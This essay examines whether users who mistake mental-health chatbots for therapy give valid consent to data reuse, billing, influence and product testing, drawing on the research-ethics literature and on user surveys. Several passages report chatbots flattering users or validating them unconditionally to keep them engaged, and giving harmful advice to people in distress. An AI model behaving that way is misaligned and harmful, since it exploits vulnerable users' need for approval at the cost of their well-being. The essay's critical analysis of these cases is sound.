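# Does believing that a chatbot is therapy invalidate a user's consent?

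## The therapeutic misconception and the idea of valid consent

The therapeutic misconception is the mistaken belief that something is personal care, directed at one's own good. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named it in 1982, after they interviewed psychiatric patients who had joined medical studies and believed the studies were treatment. Research ethicists have argued about it ever since, largely over whether a person who makes this mistake has really consented to take part. In 2023 two researchers applied the term to people who use chatbots for their mental health. Whether believing that a chatbot is therapy invalidates a user's consent depends on what the user gets wrong and on what valid consent requires.

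### How the mistake came to light

The patients in the 1982 study had enrolled in trials that assigned treatments at random. Some received a placebo (a dummy pill), and the trials were double-blind, meaning neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew who was taking what. Many patients nonetheless thought someone had picked a medication to suit them. Dunn and Palmer (2017), in *When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates’ or Subjects’ Decision Making*, quote the original definition, in which participants wrongly assume "that decisions about their care are being made solely with their benefit in mind".

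The best-known example is a college-educated woman of 25 in a study that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a lecture that Appelbaum gave in 2021, retells the interview. She knew that the researchers wanted to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups, including the placebo group, and said that assignment would be random and double-blind. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She thought each person would probably get the medication she needed. Asked what "random" meant, she gave a good answer about lotteries, then wondered aloud whether this study worked that way and decided that it did not.

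She would have passed a quiz on the consent form, but she failed to apply the information to herself, which the literature calls appreciation, as distinct from understanding. Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, describe the same gap in a schizophrenia trial, whose participants understood random assignment to a placebo but could not imagine being in the placebo group themselves. Giving people more information and clearer leaflets may therefore not correct the mistake.

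Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues followed up in 1987 with *False hopes and best data*, which reported a larger set of interviews. According to Psychiatric News, of 88 participants in psychiatric research, 60% were unaware of the random assignment, half believed that staff would adjust their dose to their clinical needs, and 44% did not recognize that they might get a placebo. One woman thought that the placebo would go only to people who might not need medication.

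The belief is a mistake because research and care follow different rules. A doctor whose patient has bad side effects can lower the dose, switch the drug or stop. An investigator follows a protocol, a written plan that fixes the dose, the schedule and often which other medicines a participant may take, because changing it for one person would spoil the comparison. Some blood tests and scans are done only to collect data. The aim of research is knowledge that will help future patients. These differences don't mean that participants fare badly. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, cite a US advisory commission that said in 2001 that participants can reasonably expect good care during a trial, and that the misconception is to think the trial's purpose is to give treatment.

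### One term, three definitions

In the original definition of the therapeutic misconception, the participant believes that somebody is choosing her treatment, and will keep adjusting it, according to what is best for her individually.

A later definition concerns purpose. By 2002 Lidz and Appelbaum, in *The therapeutic misconception*, were describing the error as a failure to see that research and ordinary treatment follow different imperatives. Henderson and 15 co-authors, including Lidz, then tried to settle the matter. They had met with other scholars at Chapel Hill in 2005, where the group could not agree on the answer to a test question. Is the purpose of a study to help only the patients enrolled in it, only future patients, or both? Everyone rejected the first answer. Some held that the purpose was to help only future patients, while others thought that helping the people enrolled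 could be a legitimate additional purpose. Doctors also disagree, and in a survey that Henderson and colleagues cite, 20% of oncologists thought the main purpose of research was to give its participants state-of-the-art therapy.

They therefore defined the misconception by the one point nobody disputed. A person has it if she does not understand that the "defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that hold beyond the people studied. This definition applies whether or not the trial might also benefit her.

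Read strictly, this consensus definition would exclude the most famous case of the therapeutic misconception. The woman who hoped that her treatment wasn't assigned by chance knew that the study existed to find out which treatment worked best, so she understood its purpose. Henderson and colleagues soften this result by listing protocol and procedures among the things that participants should understand, but the two definitions still apply to different people.

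Other writers use the term for a misjudgment of risk and benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes the tendency to overestimate a trial's benefits and underestimate its risks, and Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, use one term for both kinds of error. Henderson and colleagues deliberately excluded misjudgments of risk and benefit. They argue that people who mistake research for care may well expect too much from it, but that people can also expect too much for other reasons while knowing exactly what research is.

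The beliefs that make up the therapeutic misconception do not always occur together. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians*, a small pilot study based on interviews, found that 11 of 15 participants had false beliefs about individualized care and five had unreasonable expectations of benefit, but only four had both. Using a ten-item questionnaire, Appelbaum and Lidz similarly found in 2012 that about a quarter of the trial participants they tested wrongly believed that the study would fit treatment to the individual, while 15% were wrong about its purpose. So anyone who reports how common the therapeutic misconception is needs to say which belief they counted.

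### Misestimation and hope

Horng and Grady used a separate term, therapeutic misestimation, for misjudging risk and benefit, and explained it with three imaginary patients. All have advanced colon cancer and want to join the same phase I trial, an early study meant to find the highest dose people can tolerate. The investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5%.

Mark, a retired engineer, says that the trial is there to help people who have run out of options and that the doctors have his best interests in mind. He puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more. Susan, a journalist, states the purpose of the trial correctly and has considered that her dose might be too low to work or high enough to make her very ill. Yet she too calls the trial low-risk and guesses that her chance of benefit is 30%. Thomas, a painter, has the purpose and the odds right, and hopes to be one of the 5% who benefit.

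Mark has both the misconception and a misestimation, Susan has only a misestimation, and Thomas has neither. Horng and Grady argue that the difference matters because someone who misunderstands the nature of research is deciding about something other than the project he is being asked to join. Misestimating the odds, which are only one feature of an option, compromises a decision when the error is large or affects something especially important to the person deciding. Horng and Grady's example is a cellist who expects a 10% chance of hearing loss from a treatment when the true figure is 90%.

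They suggest that Susan's error might be neither large enough nor personal enough to compromise her choice. That seems doubtful, because she is wrong by a factor of six about the chance that a drug will help with her advanced cancer, and this error probably played a large part in her decision. Horng and Grady themselves would tolerate a misestimation only if it is not the main factor in the choice. So a misestimation can be as serious for consent as a misconception, though whether it is depends on the particular person.

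They also concede that a misconception may be tolerable if honest efforts to correct it fail and either the trial closely resembles ordinary care or the participant has a good chance of benefiting. But they do not accept encouraging the misconception, even to produce a therapeutic effect.

Misestimation can also shrink because the facts change while the belief stays the same. Heynemann and colleagues report that in phase I cancer trials run through one US government programme, tumours responded in 4.2% of patients between 1974 and 1982, and in 12.2% between 2000 and 2019. A shrinking tumour doesn't guarantee a longer life, but a patient who put the chance of a response at 30% would be less wrong now than in 1980. The line between research and care also shifts, though more slowly, as hospitals build trials into routine treatment.

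Hope differs from both errors because it involves no belief about the odds. Horng and Grady hold that hope alone never compromises consent and that investigators should encourage it. *The role of therapeutic optimism in recruitment to a clinical trial* is more guarded, citing the argument that hope shapes how people take in information, and so can bias their decisions and expose them to exploitation. Both views can be right. Thomas's hope is harmless as long as he would still put his odds at 5% when asked.

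### What valid consent does

Consent is valid when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. For example, a surgeon who cuts open a patient's abdomen would be committing assault without her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people consent to an act under a certain description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam has consented only to the exam, not to the same touch for another purpose.

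Consent is usually considered valid if the person is capable of deciding, has enough information and acts voluntarily. Philosophers disagree about how much information is enough. On the demanding view, called autonomous authorization, consent without substantial understanding is not consent, while other views require less. Appelbaum took a strict view. According to Dunn and Palmer, he argued in 2002 that researchers may depart from personal care partly because the participant knowingly gives up her claim to a doctor's undivided loyalty, and that her consent is invalid if she doesn't realize she is giving it up.

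To call consent invalid is a narrower charge than it sounds, and it is easy to confuse with other complaints.

An unwise choice can still be valid. If an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her doctors must honour her refusal, even though she may die and they may think the decision terrible. But a patient whose surgeon lies to get her into the operating theatre has not validly consented, even if she comes out healthier. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that people who benefit from a research trial, and suffer little or no physical harm, may still be wronged if they lacked information essential to their decision, a wrong that bioethicists call a dignitary injury.

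Another complaint is that the provider acted badly. The two complaints often go together, and in law a lack of informed consent can ground a claim for negligence or battery. But one can apply without the other. Suppose a doctor gives a clear and fair explanation, and the patient could follow it but doesn't bother. It is hard to blame the doctor, yet whether the patient's consent is valid is much disputed. Or suppose the doctor skips the explanation, and the patient happens to be a specialist in the disease. The doctor may have been careless, but the patient knew what she was agreeing to.

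Invalid consent is also different from an unenforceable contract. Some legal scholars want courts to refuse to enforce surrogate pregnancy contracts, arguing that nobody should forcibly take a baby from the woman who bore it. They can still hold that she validly consented to the pregnancy and that the clinic did not wrong her by treating her. Her consent determined what the clinic could do to her body at the time, but it did not bind her to give up the child afterwards.

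### Jane and her chatbot

In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) applied the therapeutic misconception to chatbots using an invented patient, Jane, who has depression and anxiety. She travels about two hours a week to see her therapist, and after a layoff she can hardly afford it. The therapist offers her a chatbot for $10 a month. It will track Jane's mood, deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (structured exercises for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits) when she seems distressed, send weekly reports and raise an alarm if she gets much worse. Jane will see the therapist only as needed.

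For a month, Jane's symptoms ease and she tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Then a new job makes her anxious and she mentions suicidal thoughts. The chatbot asks her to rate her depression, recommends exercises and reading, gives her hotline numbers and alerts the therapist, who calls. Jane says that the chatbot's limited responses let her down and that she did not get the care she needed.

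Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon call this a therapeutic misconception, which they describe as overestimating the support the chatbot could give and underestimating its limits. In Horng and Grady's terms, this is largely a misestimation, which can happen in ordinary care as easily as in research. Jane is right about much else. Her therapist did suggest the chatbot with Jane's circumstances in mind, and in Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's account, its main purpose was to make therapy cheaper and easier for her to reach and to help the therapist look after her. Jane misjudged how well the chatbot would cope with a crisis.

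Some misconception remains. Jane may have thought the chatbot was a replacement for her therapist, when the therapist had presented it as a support. In that case she was wrong about its role rather than its skill. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon also suggest that the therapist may have had reasons of her own, such as monitoring more patients and earning more. If she set up the arrangement for those reasons, Jane was wrong about whose interests it served, which is much closer to what Appelbaum found in 1982.

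However, the case gives little reason to call Jane's consent invalid. How a chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts matters to someone with depression, so her misestimation is of the personal kind that Horng and Grady worry about. But she agreed because she was short of money and lived far away, and she kept her therapist. A more accurate picture of the chatbot probably would not have made her refuse. Her error also depends on the technology, because a chatbot that handled the crisis better would have made the same expectation more reasonable. She still would not have learned from its greater skill whose interests it served.

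Jane is also unusually well protected. Her therapist explained the chatbot beforehand and called when her mood collapsed. Someone who downloads an app on their own may get neither, and can be wrong about what they are talking to as well as how much it can do.

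## What users consent to, and what they may be wrong about

A mistaken belief can invalidate a user's consent only if something required her consent, and it is not obvious that anything did. Consent is needed only for what would otherwise be "illegal or unethical" (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025, *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*). Someone who buys a self-help book for depression and comes to think of its author as her therapist is mistaken, but the author has done nothing to her that required consent. Using a chatbot looks much the same. The user opens the app, types, reads the replies and closes it when she likes, and nothing in this seems illegal or unethical.

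This objection is right if we consider only the conversation. Showing a user a breathing exercise she asked for wrongs her no more than lending her a library book of them. But unlike a book, a chatbot can also store what she writes, bill her every month and adapt its replies to her mood. *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* (Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx, 2019) also distinguishes AI therapy from self-help materials, because a person works through a manual alone, while the algorithm responds to her with no expert guiding it.

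### What needs the user's permission

Storing and reusing what people confide is the clearest case. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, compare digital platforms with an ordinary therapist's office. Therapists occasionally record a session to train or evaluate staff, usually less than once a year. They first ask for consent on a separate form, and the client can withdraw it at any time. Digital platforms can record every session, and often do, to train and improve their AI models. For consent, they mostly rely on terms of service, which few people read or understand and which users often have to accept or refuse as a whole. Someone whose employer provides the platform may have to accept the terms or go without care.

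Larrauri and colleagues argue that training a model on a patient's words needs its own opt-in, clearly separate from consent to treatment. Their main reason is that nobody can foresee where the data will end up. A company can combine transcripts with other records and infer things the patient never disclosed, and employers or insurers could use the resulting profiles to identify people with costly conditions. Even with names removed, others can sometimes link the data back to a person. Once a company has trained a model on the data, withdrawing consent may not undo the training. A chatbot does have to store a user's words for a while to answer them, and for longer if it is to refer to them in later conversations. A user who starts a conversation agrees to that storage, but not to the use of her words to build another product.

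Charging users also requires their consent, of an everyday kind, and they may be wrong about what they are buying. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles and reported that some commercial chatbots offer immediate support from mental health professionals, but usually not for free. A user who wrongly thinks her basic subscription includes this support is paying for something she won't get.

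Consent to influence is harder to judge, because most influence needs no permission. Friends, novelists and advertisers all try to change people's minds without asking. A mental-health chatbot, however, deliberately works on a distressed person's view of themselves. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) reproduces an exchange with Woebot, then one of the most popular chatbots for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). When a user enters the thought that nobody loves them, Woebot asks whether the thought assumes that one bad event will make everything bad from now on, labels the error overgeneralization, and invites the user to reword the thought. This is cognitive restructuring, a standard CBT technique. The user chose it from a menu that called it "Thought challenger", so there is little doubt that they agreed to it.

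The same conversation can influence users in ways they did not agree to. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Scientific American that companies code AI therapists to keep people on the platform for as long as possible by validating them unconditionally. RealClearBooks' *The Problem Isn't AI Therapy* (2025) reprints her remarks. Wright was describing her profession's greatest concern and gave no measurements, and her claim may not be true of every product. Where it is true, the company is using a vulnerable person's need for approval to keep her typing. A user who asked for help questioning her gloomy thoughts did not agree to be influenced in this way.

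Companies can also test product changes on users. Suppose a company gives a random half of its subscribers a warmer version of its chatbot and counts how many cancel. It is running an experiment, as the investigators did in the psychiatric trials of 1982, except that only the company will learn the results. Not every change is an experiment, and asking permission for each update would be absurd, but even an ordinary update can change how the chatbot responds to a user who confides in it. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable", as the newsletter writer valethrum recounts in *We Build Around It*. If a company made such a change on purpose to see how people with depression would react, it would need their consent.

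### The beliefs inside "this is therapy"

A user who says "this is therapy" may believe several things, some of which are true only of certain products. Purpose-built mental-health chatbots, such as Wysa, follow a therapeutic method, usually CBT. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, answer questions on any subject. Companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, simulate a friend or partner.

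The simplest belief is that a human being or a licensed clinician is involved. This is false for assistants and companions, and usually false for purpose-built chatbots, although clinicians may oversee them. Kabrel (2025) argues in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* that such oversight is no substitute for a licence, which brings training, supervision and accountability. Some companion characters are labelled "therapist", and *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* warns that this sets false expectations. The belief is true for Jane, the patient in Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's example, because her therapist gets the chatbot's reports.

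Whether a user's words are legally confidential depends on who runs the service. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information collected in clinical encounters, but Larrauri and colleagues note that many digital mental health platforms fall outside it. Users who believe their conversations are legally confidential are therefore often wrong about purpose-built chatbots, and almost always wrong about assistants or companions used through an ordinary consumer account, since no clinical encounter takes place. Other laws still apply, including consumer protection and wiretapping statutes, and European law protects personal data more broadly. But the American rules largely target misleading or undisclosed practices, so a company that describes its data use somewhere in its terms may comply with them and still do things that would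 get a therapist into serious trouble.

A user's belief that the method works for her condition is about odds, so if she is wrong, she has a therapeutic misestimation. Of her beliefs, this one is the most likely to be true. Grodniewicz and Hohol cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, particularly in the short term. But Kabrel notes that most studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. Chatbots can harm people with other conditions. For example, the US National Eating Disorders Association took a chatbot called Tessa offline after it gave harmful weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders.

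Grodniewicz and Hohol also describe the "efficacy overflow argument", a bad argument that marketing often implies. It says that because a chatbot uses the principles of CBT, and CBT has good evidence behind it, the chatbot does too. But the evidence for CBT comes from trained therapists working one-to-one over many sessions. Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots also don't show that an assistant or a companion works as therapy. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* observes that companies design assistants to provide information and solutions, and companions to act as friends, neither of which is a therapist's job.

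Users may also believe that the provider must put their interests first. A therapist is a fiduciary, meaning someone with that duty, but the maker of a chatbot ordinarily is not, whichever of the three products it sells. Therapists and chatbot companies both make money from their clients, so the difference shows when a client's interests conflict with the provider's income. If a client has recovered and no longer needs her weekly session, her therapist has a duty to tell her so, even though it means losing money. A chatbot company in the same position can usually go on billing her.

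The Ethics Centre's *Does your therapy bot really care about you?* notes that regulators such as the Psychology Board of Australia can also hold psychologists to account for breaching their duty, but that accountability for therapy bots is less clear. It gives the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and both denied responsibility. Jane is better placed, but only because her therapist still has duties to her, which the company that makes her chatbot does not take on.

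A user may believe that someone will act if she is in danger. Jane's chatbot would alert her therapist to any major change in her mood, so that a person could step in. A person who downloads a similar app on her own may get only a hotline number to ring herself. How chatbots handle crises was the most common safety concern in Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' review, appearing in 20 articles. In one test, a user posing as a child reported being raped, and the chatbot's reply included the words "it also shows me how much you care about connexion". A newer model would probably give a better answer, but that would not mean a person would call an ambulance. So the belief is generally false of all three products when people use them alone. A company could make it true by adding alerts and paying people to respond to them, but a user could not tell from the quality of the conversation whether the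 company had done so.

The hardest belief to assess is that the chatbot understands the user and cares about her, partly because understanding and caring are different things. In 2023 Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel argued that chatbots lack understanding. As Grodniewicz and Hohol summarise the argument, chatbots cannot give and ask for reasons or explain the concepts they use, and so cannot help a person gain insight into herself. Grodniewicz and Hohol reply that a CBT exercise may still help her see how her thoughts and feelings connect, which is at least part of self-understanding. The argument is also weaker now that large language models produce reasons and explanations on request. Anyone who denies that they understand has to show that they produce these without understanding them, which is harder than showing that they cannot produce them.

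The belief that a chatbot cares about its users has less support. Woebot's script included the line "we can get through this together", and Grodniewicz and Hohol remark that Woebot is no more "together" with its users than an umbrella is with its owner in the rain. There is little reason to think that a general-purpose assistant or a companion chatbot cares either, although companion chatbots encourage the belief most, because their makers sell companionship.

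A user can feel understood without believing that anything understands her. *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person* opens with a student who knows that she is talking to a computer and still feels heard. Researchers study such feelings as the digital therapeutic alliance, the bond and shared goals that a user perceives with a chatbot. People answering one questionnaire say whether they trust the app to guide them towards their personal goals, and they can say yes without holding any false beliefs.

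Sedlakova has since proposed treating conversational AI as a fictional character instead of a digital therapist (*AI in psychotherapy*, Digital Society Initiative, 2025). This fits the student's case well, since people cry over characters in novels without believing they exist. Unlike a novel's publisher, however, a chatbot's provider receives a record of what the user has confided.

### What counts as therapy

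Some users will say that they are in therapy without having thought about any of this. Whether they are wrong depends on what therapy is, which people have disputed for as long as there have been chatbots. Ranisch and Meier (2026), in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, trace the dispute to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, partly as a parody, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby reported on a program that he meant to use for therapy. Colby judged such programs by whether talking to them could benefit a person with a mental disorder, and he imagined computers treating several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought it immoral to give a computer any role that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love", even if patients got better.

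If Colby is right that therapy is whatever technique relieves the symptoms, then a chatbot that relieves them provides therapy. *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (2025) distinguishes specific factors, the procedures peculiar to one treatment, from common factors, which many treatments share, such as the relationship with the therapist and the expectation of getting better. The more the specific factors matter, the stronger Colby's position. Grodniewicz and Hohol point out that some writing exercises reduce distress in certain groups without any therapeutic relationship. But psychologists have argued for about a century over which factors make therapy effective, and even a founding textbook of CBT, the most technique-focused of the popular therapies, devotes a chapter to the therapeutic relationship.

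People who think the relationship is the treatment are on Weizenbaum's side. In *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, one commenter says they began to heal when a therapist was openly horrified by their childhood. A chatbot could express horror in the same words, but they would probably do less for someone who knew that nobody was horrified. *The algorithmic patient* warns of a "Turing Trap", the temptation to judge AI therapy by whether it reproduces the results of human therapy, such as fewer symptoms. That is a trap only if therapy is more than its results, and Colby would have denied that it is.

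Sedlakova and Trachsel hold that a chatbot is not a therapist, because it is not a subject or an agent, though people may experience and treat it as if it were. For that reason, they don't consider it a mere tool either. They call it a new artifact, somewhere between a tool and a therapist. This is a fair description of how people behave around chatbots, but it doesn't establish what anyone owes those people.

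Much of this debate is about how a relationship feels, such as whether it is warm or empathetic, but the duties in a relationship matter more for consent. The American Psychological Association's description of therapy, which Grodniewicz and Hohol cite, distinguishes it from talking to a friend because a therapist has professional training, works in a structured setting and focuses solely on the client's well-being. A therapist has to keep her clients' secrets even if she is cold to them, while the maker of a chatbot that users find warm may owe them no more than any company owes its customers.

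Kabrel's case against presenting chatbots as psychotherapy cites both gaps in the evidence and a lack of licensing and accountability. Better trials could close the gaps in the evidence, such as the absence of long-term follow-up, but they can't provide licensing or accountability.

A user who says she is in therapy may be right if she means that she is doing exercises that relieve her depression, but she is usually wrong if she means that someone has a therapist's duties towards her. It is more useful to ask which of these beliefs she holds, and which of the company's acts they affect, than to define "therapy", because a definition would not tell us what she means.

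### Which beliefs matter for which acts

In the table, a belief bears on an act if learning the truth could give the user a reason to refuse that particular act.

| Belief | Storing and reusing disclosures | Charging money | Influencing her mind | Testing changes on her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human or licensed clinician is involved | Yes: she expects a clinician to control the records | Yes, if she thinks she is paying for a clinician's time | Yes: she may follow advice that she would otherwise check | Yes: she assumes that a clinician approves the changes |
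| What I say is legally confidential | Yes, directly | Only if she would not subscribe without it | Hardly | Only if the test uses her transcripts |
| The method works for my condition | Hardly | Yes: this is what she is paying for | Yes, directly | Yes, if the change affects the method |
| The provider must put my interests first | Yes, if reuse serves the company | Yes: she expects to hear when she no longer needs it | Yes, if the influence serves the company | Yes, directly |
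| Someone will act if I am in danger | Hardly | Yes, if she thinks the price includes it | Yes: she may take on painful material alone | Yes, if the change affects how it handles a crisis |
| It understands and cares about me | Yes: she may think she is confiding in a friend | Yes, if she pays to keep the relationship | Yes: she gives its approval more weight | Yes: she may take a change in tone for a change of heart |

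Denise is an invented subscriber who has had mild depression since her divorce. She found a purpose-built chatbot on her own and pays $15 a month for it. Most nights she does a CBT exercise, and after two months she is sleeping better and has started seeing her friends again. She tells her sister that she is in therapy. The company's terms, which she accepted without reading, allow it to train new models on her conversations and test changes on subscribers.

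Denise knows she is talking to a program and doesn't imagine that it loves her. She thinks the method suits her depression, and she is probably right. But she also believes three things that are false in her case: that the law protects what she types as it would protect what she told a psychologist, that the company must put her interests first, and that someone would phone her if she wrote that she wanted to die.

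Suppose a user tells a chatbot about an affair she has never mentioned to anyone, and it takes her through an exercise on guilt. She wrongly believes the conversation is confidential, but the exercise is what she asked for. Six months later, the company trains a new model on the transcript. Her mistake now matters, because she thought nobody could use her words except to help her.

Denise would object to the later use of her words. Her mistake may have affected the conversation too, since she might have kept quiet about the affair had she known the law. But suppose the company had deleted the transcript as soon as she closed the app and had never used it for anything else. She would have been just as wrong about the law and typed the same things, yet it is hard to see how anyone would have wronged her. A different subscriber might refuse to use any service that lacked a therapist's legal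 protection. For her, the lack of protection would be a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led her to refuse, and it would count against her consent to the whole subscription, including the $15.

Denise's belief that someone would phone her bears on her consent to pay, if she thinks she is buying a safety net. It also bears on her consent to the exercises, because alone at midnight she may start on memories that she would otherwise have saved for a conversation with her doctor. It has almost no bearing on whether the company may train a model on her words.

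Later the company gives a randomly chosen half of its subscribers, including Denise, a warmer version of the chatbot to see whether they stay longer. She notices that the chatbot agrees with her more often and concludes that it has adjusted to her progress. She thinks her version was chosen for her good when it was assigned at random, which is very close to what Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz heard from patients in 1982. Her belief that the company must put her first is directly relevant to this test. It is much less relevant to the nightly exercises, which she chose for herself and which help her whether or not the company has that duty.

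The separate opt-in that Larrauri and colleagues propose would solve only part of this. Suppose the company asked Denise on a separate screen, in plain language, whether it could train new models on her conversations, and she understood and agreed. She could still tell her sister that she was in therapy and expect the phone call.

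## How common the belief is

There is no good estimate of how many users share Denise's beliefs. Recent surveys have mostly asked people whether they talk to chatbots about their mental health, not what they think the chatbot is giving them. Interviewers have asked a few dozen users about their beliefs. Some wrongly thought the law protected what they typed, and others had a realistic view of what a chatbot can do in a crisis.

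### How many people say they use a chatbot for therapy

YouGov came closest to asking people directly whether they regard a chatbot as therapy. Its *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports two online surveys from spring 2026, each of about 1,100 US adult citizens. Only 6% said they had used AI for therapy, though another 17% would consider it. More had used it for advice on a personal matter (25%) or for companionship (14%). Apparently, many people who confide in a chatbot don't call it therapy. The 6% comes from roughly 65 people, and the margin of error is about four percentage points.

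Surveys with broader questions get much higher figures. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 and found that about 35% used AI at least one day in a typical week to "discuss or deal with" mental health concerns. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in which 53.6% used AI to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026) reports a study in JAMA Pediatrics in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count towards the George Mason figure but probably not YouGov's. The surveys also covered different age groups and recruited people in different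 ways, so the wording is only part of the reason for the spread.

None of these figures measures what users believe. A person who has used AI "for therapy" may have been practising exercises set by a real therapist, knowing that the chatbot was not one. Others may have used it for therapy but be too embarrassed to say so. Verasight's *A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively* (2026) found that 35% of 1,000 US adults think badly of people who "use AI as a therapist or mentor", while 10% think well of them. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, nearly two-thirds of the young users had told nobody about their use.

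Most people prefer therapists to chatbots in surveys that compare the two. According to YouGov, 55% of Americans think AI is worse at therapy than professionals are, and 10% think it is better. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 US users rated answers written by chatbots and by licensed therapists, and 74% said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support. But the 99 heaviest users in Ueda's survey, who used AI for their mental health daily or for long stretches several days a week, rated the two almost equally.

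Even so, rating a chatbot as highly as a therapist is a judgment about how well it works, not a therapeutic misconception. The judgment may be correct or a misestimation. Someone can hold it while knowing that the company owes her nothing, and someone who much prefers human therapists can still assume that a chatbot must keep her secrets. Ueda also found that people who had thought about suicide in the past year were more likely to be heavy users. The belief that someone will act if they are in danger could matter a great deal for them, but the survey did not cover it.

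### What users tell interviewers

Health privacy rules such as HIPAA do not ordinarily cover conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, but some users believe they do. The best evidence about this belief comes from *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews from August and September 2024 with 21 US adults who used such a chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed the rules covered their conversations. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies, and 17 had only vague ideas about what happened to their data.

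One interviewee was a student who couldn't afford a counsellor. She had signed confidentiality papers with therapists before, and assumed that ChatGPT's version was somewhere in "what I click to agree and submit". But she had been looking for "things that didn't feel like therapy". If YouGov had asked her whether she used AI for therapy, she might well have said no, and the survey would have missed her false belief that the company had agreed to keep her words confidential.

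Other interviewees were more suspicious. Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their conversations. One said that whoever ran the chatbot cared about money, not her, so she at least did not expect the company to put her first. Another would accept the reuse of her words. She said part of her hoped her data would be used to train AI, because it might spare other people what she had gone through.

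Seven out of 21 is a third, but we can't conclude from this study that a third of all users make this mistake. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere between about 17% and 55%. Kwesi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and they warn that its users tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology. They also had no chat logs to compare with what people told them. They did leave the word "privacy" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about it.

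For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used large language models for support. These users valued the models for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness. They considered the models inadequate for suicidal thoughts, trauma and complicated social situations, which they thought needed a person. Jane, by contrast, expected her chatbot to cope when she mentioned suicide.

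These users set their limits partly by comparing the chatbot with therapy they had already had. Someone whose first experience of anything like therapy is a chatbot can't make that comparison, and may well expect more of it. A user could also know that a chatbot is bad in a crisis but be wrong about whether it will alert anyone and who can read the transcript afterwards.

In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, Chan and Tse (2026) did report a therapeutic misconception, but among students taking a course in AI literacy. They analysed written reflections by 69 Hong Kong secondary school students aged 13 to 17, who watched a short video, tried out emotional messages on a chatbot, and then answered the question "Would you open up to an AI chatbot therapist?" Eighteen fully supported the idea and 28 opposed it. Sixteen would use a chatbot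 for trivial matters only, five were unsure and two took no clear position.

Chan and Tse say that some students thought AI could offer therapy akin to a professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice", but they don't say how many. By Horng and Grady's definitions, a belief about the quality of advice is mainly a misestimation. The students had come mainly to learn about AI, not to get help, and their teachers had just told them about its limits, so they may have been warier than teenagers who turn to a chatbot for help. The chatbot was also already called a therapist in the question, so a student who used the word in reply may just have been repeating it.

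### People who answer a different question

Research ethicists have had this trouble with wording for years. In one of the higher estimates from Appelbaum and his collaborators, Lidz and colleagues interviewed 225 people enrolled in 44 clinical studies and judged that 62% had a therapeutic misconception. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (2006) reports that 31% of the 225 wrongly thought the study would tailor their treatment to them, and 51% had unreasonable beliefs about the benefits. Some people made both mistakes, so about half of those judged to have a misconception were wrong only about benefit. Under Horng and Grady's definitions, many of them would have a misestimation instead, which would put the rate of misconception well below 62%.

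Kim, Wilson and De Vries (2015), in *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?*, suggested that some of the rest is an artefact of the question. If you ask someone at a gym what it is for, she will probably say "getting fit". She knows that the owner runs it to make money, but she has given her own reason for going. Kim and colleagues suspected that people asked about the purpose of a study likewise give their own reason for joining.

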